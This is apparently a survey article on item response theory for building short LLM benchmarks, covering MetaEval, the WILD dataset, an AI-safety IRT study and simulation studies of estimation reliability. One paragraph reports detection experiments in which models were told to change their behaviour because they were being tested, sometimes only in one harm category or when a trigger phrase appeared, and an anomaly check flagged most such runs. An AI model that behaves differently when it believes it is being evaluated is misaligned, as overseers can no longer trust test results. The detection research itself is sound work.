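*MetaEval* used 213 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 80% for fitting and 20% for testing. Its formula assumes that a model either knows an item or doesn't. Discrimination is then how much more strongly a model favours the correct option if it knows the item. The method groups items with similar fitted values and keeps one from each group.

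The paper compares this with clustering on passes and failures but not with random subsets, so the last column of the table gives the average error expected from a random subset, calculated from the usual standard error for a model that scores 50%. The error would be slightly lower for other scores.

| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Average error, MetaEval | Expected error, random subset |
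|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 300 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | about 5,700 | 300 | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 756 | 125 | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 125 | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |
| GPQA | 546 | 125 | 2.7 points | 3.1 points |

The best result was on MMLU-Pro, where 2.5% of the items gave an average error of 1.2 points. A random subset would need about 1,000 items to match that, so the fitted values reduced the number of items needed by roughly two thirds, much less than the 97.5% reduction relative to the full benchmark. On GPQA, MetaEval was only slightly better than random selection, and clustering on passes and failures did better than both, with an error of 2.1 points.

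*MetaEval* also tested the discrimination values more directly, by predicting the test models' scores once from the most discriminating items and once from items with discrimination near zero. Prediction errors were 4.8 to 7.9 points lower with the most discriminating items, depending on the benchmark. The values therefore carried over, at least partly, to other models from the same leaderboard.

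In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) built a larger dataset, WILD, with complete results for 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They fitted the item values on 55 models, tested them on the other ten, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, in predicting a model's score on unseen items from the same task.

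| Method | 4 items | 16 items | 64 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average, adjusted towards other models' average | 14.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression on earlier models' results | 8.9 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 2PL with the most informative items | 7.7 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Several abilities, with items chosen to suit | 7.4 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Most of the benefit comes when the test is very short. With 128 items, the methods differ by less than a point, partly because each target score is based on only 128 unseen items and is therefore noisy. Even someone who knew that a model's true pass rate was 50% would miss its score by about 3.5 points on average.

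In a harder test, the researchers predicted an AI model's scores on 112 tasks from which it had answered no items. An item response model that estimates several abilities for each AI model had an average error below 7 points after 16 adaptively chosen items, and below 6 after 128. This is possible because a single factor explains almost 70% of the variation in the WILD results. An error of 7 points is small enough to place an unknown model roughly, but far too large to separate leading models.

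The number of items is also a poor measure of cost. For GPT-4o, an average item from one table-reading task cost 60 times as much as an MMLU question on world religions. Krumdick and colleagues divided each item's expected information by the tokens it would use. Choosing items by this ratio cut the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000, while random selection needed almost 400,000. Choosing only the cheapest items worked badly because many of them provided little information.

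### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, tests the item values themselves as well as the subsets. It covers 192 chat models, from 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. The researchers removed items that had no usable answers or on which every model had the same result, which left 5,067. A model passes an item when it gives the response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request.

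To check discrimination, they randomly split the models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. Averaged over ten such splits, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of harmful requests.

Selecting the items with the highest estimated discrimination out of hundreds also tends to select items whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose every item truly has a = 1 and b = 0, and each half contains 90 models of known ability. The estimates of a would have a standard error of about 0.28, so the top 5% of items in the first half would average about 1.57 there and 1 in the second half. Their average estimate would fall to 64% of its original value even though all the items were equally discriminating. The actual losses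 were greater because a plain 2PL fit puts no upper limit on discrimination. If an item happens to separate stronger from weaker models perfectly, the fit keeps improving as the item's estimated discrimination increases.

The remedy was to add priors that make extreme values less plausible. The top items then kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. Some of this improvement is automatic, since the priors pull the values in both halves towards the same centre. Even with the priors, an item that looks exceptionally discriminating in one set of models usually looks less so in another.

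The case for giving each item its own discrimination depends partly on the statistical criterion. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks. But the Rasch model, which assumes equal discrimination, did better on seven of them under BIC, a criterion that penalizes extra parameters more heavily.

The researchers next looked for abilities shared between benchmarks and found three: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. Together, these explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities. For each one, the researchers built a fixed 25-item test and tried it on models they had left out of the fit. The errors appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1.

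| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Together, the three tests use less than 2% of the items. Choosing the items helped most with ranking models by truthfulness and made almost no difference for contextual harm.

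Adaptive tests were shorter still. On three of the benchmarks, rankings from about ten items correlated with the full ranking at 0.92 to 0.94. The adaptive tests' errors were 18% to 34% lower than those from ten random items, but the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 items. With 50, random items were at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks. This is likely because a random sample's error keeps falling as the sample grows, while more items don't help a prediction from one fitted ability account for whatever that ability leaves out.

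The definition of the full score can matter more than which items are in the subset. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful, so strict models tend to score badly on it and well on HarmBench. Averaging all eight benchmarks therefore cancels part of the difference between strict and permissive models. The researchers recovered the ranking by this average with a correlation of 0.65 using 25 random items. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.82, a larger gain than any method of choosing items achieved.

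In the same study, a 40-item test distinguished 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. That is easier than distinguishing them on a particular benchmark, because each pair had eight chances to differ, and the models ranged from very small to very large. The 41 pairs that the test could not distinguish had similar abilities but still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items.

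If the item values are sound, they should also help detect unusual patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy items and passing hard ones. The researchers told models to be extremely cautious because they were being tested, then applied a standard check for improbable patterns. With the threshold set to flag 10% of normal models, the check caught 90% of runs in which models changed their behaviour only in their weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase set off the change. It caught only 35% of runs in which models were cautious throughout, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model.

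### Old item values and new models

All three studies split their models at random, so the test models were on average no newer or stronger than those used for fitting. Evaluators usually face the harder problem of measuring a model released after the item values were fitted. The developers of the safety tests say that future models will need their own calibration.

Krumdick and colleagues tested one newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks. Letting it reason at length did not make its scores noticeably harder to predict. This is encouraging, but a result from one model can't show whether a short test would rank several new models correctly.

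Stronger models are a particular problem because researchers leave out items that every model failed when they fit the data. Such items have no finite difficulty estimate. The safety study removed them, while Krumdick and colleagues excluded them from the fit and predicted that any new model would fail them too. These items may be the ones that would separate the next generation of models, so a short test can become saturated while the full benchmark still has useful hard items.

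### Simulations in which the truth is known

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions. They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used LLM benchmarks and generated response matrices with three item response models. They then tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain sampling, variational inference, and a neural method like the one used in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

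The classical tools could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. The tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Both conditions are common. *Lost in Benchmarks?* had only 12 models, and public leaderboards often contain clusters of variants of the same base model.

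A calculation shows why the number of models matters so much. Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 0, the models' abilities follow a standard normal distribution, and the evaluator knows those abilities exactly.

| Models | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The 95% interval for this item's discrimination would run from about 0.5 to 1.5 with 100 models, and would include zero with 12. Real fits are less precise because the evaluator also has to estimate the models' abilities. Adding items does not solve this problem, since each item adds its own unknown values. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found the same pattern in its simulations, where halving the errors in the item values took about four times as many models.

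*Reliable and Efficient* proposes amortized calibration, which predicts an item's values instead of estimating each item separately from many models' answers, to reduce the cost of fitting. The paper starts from the problem that random subsets save money but make a model's score depend on which items it gets.

Item response theory looks much stronger in Kang's simulations of incomplete tables, where models take different items. A plain average then favors models that took easier items. Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and takes items with a difficulty of 1, while another has an ability of −0.5 and takes items with a difficulty of −1.5. Each model's ability is one logit above the difficulty of its items, so with a discrimination of a = 1 both are expected to score 73%, even though their abilities differ by 2.5 logits.

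Kang simulated this problem in four settings and compared the rankings with the true order. The table gives the average Spearman correlations over 20 runs.

| Simulated setting | Share of table filled | Range of difficulty | Plain average | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.6 logits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 logits | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Driverless cars | 60% | 2.5 logits | 0.916 | 1.000 |
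| Security products | 67% | 3.5 logits | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In a broader set of 150 conditions, the plain average did worst when 70% of the results were missing, difficulty ranged over 5 logits, and the missing results depended on difficulty. Its correlation with the true order fell to 0.24, while the 2PL's correlation never fell below 0.993. When results were missing at random, the average's lowest correlation was 0.77, so most of the drop came from the pattern of missing results.

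These simulations favour item response theory, as Kang acknowledges, because the 2PL generated the data. The data were also unusually clean, since every filled cell in the 150 conditions summarised 100 trials, whereas most LLM leaderboards have one run per item. Kang did not test the Rasch model, so the results support adjusting for difficulty but do not show that estimating discrimination adds anything. They apply mainly to tables with gaps, because when every model has taken every item, the average cannot favour a model for taking easier ones.

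### Can a few items overcome the noise?

Some researchers have found that item response methods do not work well on LLM benchmarks. Wang cites two such results from 2024, one by Madaan and colleagues in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* and one from an earlier project of Wang's. Wang's explanation is that a few items cannot give a reliable signal when prediction noise is high.

Suppose two models are 0.1 logits apart, which is 2.5 percentage points on items with discrimination a = 1 that they pass about half of the time. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take about 1,570 items, even if every item had a = 2 and matched the models' level. Ten well-chosen items can roughly sort a pool that runs from tiny models to the largest, but they can't put neighbours on a leaderboard in order.

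Researchers have three main remedies, and each addresses only part of the problem. Priors make the item values more stable, as the split-half check showed, but they don't reduce the noise in a new model's answers.

Repeated runs reduce that noise, but they use up the savings from a shorter test. In Miller's example of evenly spread chances of passing, one run on each of 100 items gives a score with a standard error of 5 points. Ten runs on each of ten items take about as much computation and give a standard error of 10 points. Repetition therefore makes most sense when no other suitable items are available. It also doesn't help much with fitting item values, because running the same model again does not add another independent test taker, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out.

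The third reply is to use the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. In that paper's simulations, adding probabilities from 50 models to pass-or-fail results from 100 others improved the item values slightly more than adding pass-or-fail results from another 100 models. But the size of this benefit depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which the researchers chose themselves. Adding pass-or-fail results to precise probabilities at first made the item values worse, because the method gave both kinds of result equal weight.

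Probabilities are also unavailable for many commercial models and for models that reason before they answer. Probabilities and pass-or-fail results may not measure quite the same thing. For 22 models with both, pass-or-fail results tended to give higher estimates of ability.

### Reproducing a ranking does not make it right

Studies of small tests usually treat the full benchmark's score as the truth, which makes the small test look more accurate than it is. The small test's items are also in the full benchmark, so chance results on them push both scores in the same direction. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the score on a random half of a 500-item benchmark typically differs from the full score by 2.2 points, but from the true pass rate by 3.2. A test with all 500 items would match the full score exactly and still typically differ from the true pass rate by 2.2 points. Krumdick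 and colleagues avoid this problem by checking their predictions only against items they didn't use to make them.

The full benchmark's ranking may also be wrong. In the running example, a benchmark with 500 items puts the better of two models ahead about 75% of the time, so a short test that always reproduced the benchmark's order would still be wrong about 25% of the time.

A more serious problem is that fitted values can preserve a benchmark's faults. On the bAbI deduction task, for example, items that reflected the models' tendency to name certain animals could get high discrimination values, so a method that selects informative items would keep them. The shorter test might reproduce the full test's ranking very closely but measure deduction just as badly.

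Predicting results on other tasks is a stricter test than reproducing results on the same benchmark, because a fault in one task may not affect the others. This is the main advantage of the WILD study's 112 held-out tasks. But those are mostly short tasks with clear answers, and many come from the same benchmarks as the tasks used for testing. A habit that helps a model with multiple-choice questions in general could still be mistaken for ability. Ruling that out requires a different kind of evidence, such as the models' performance on long pieces of real work.
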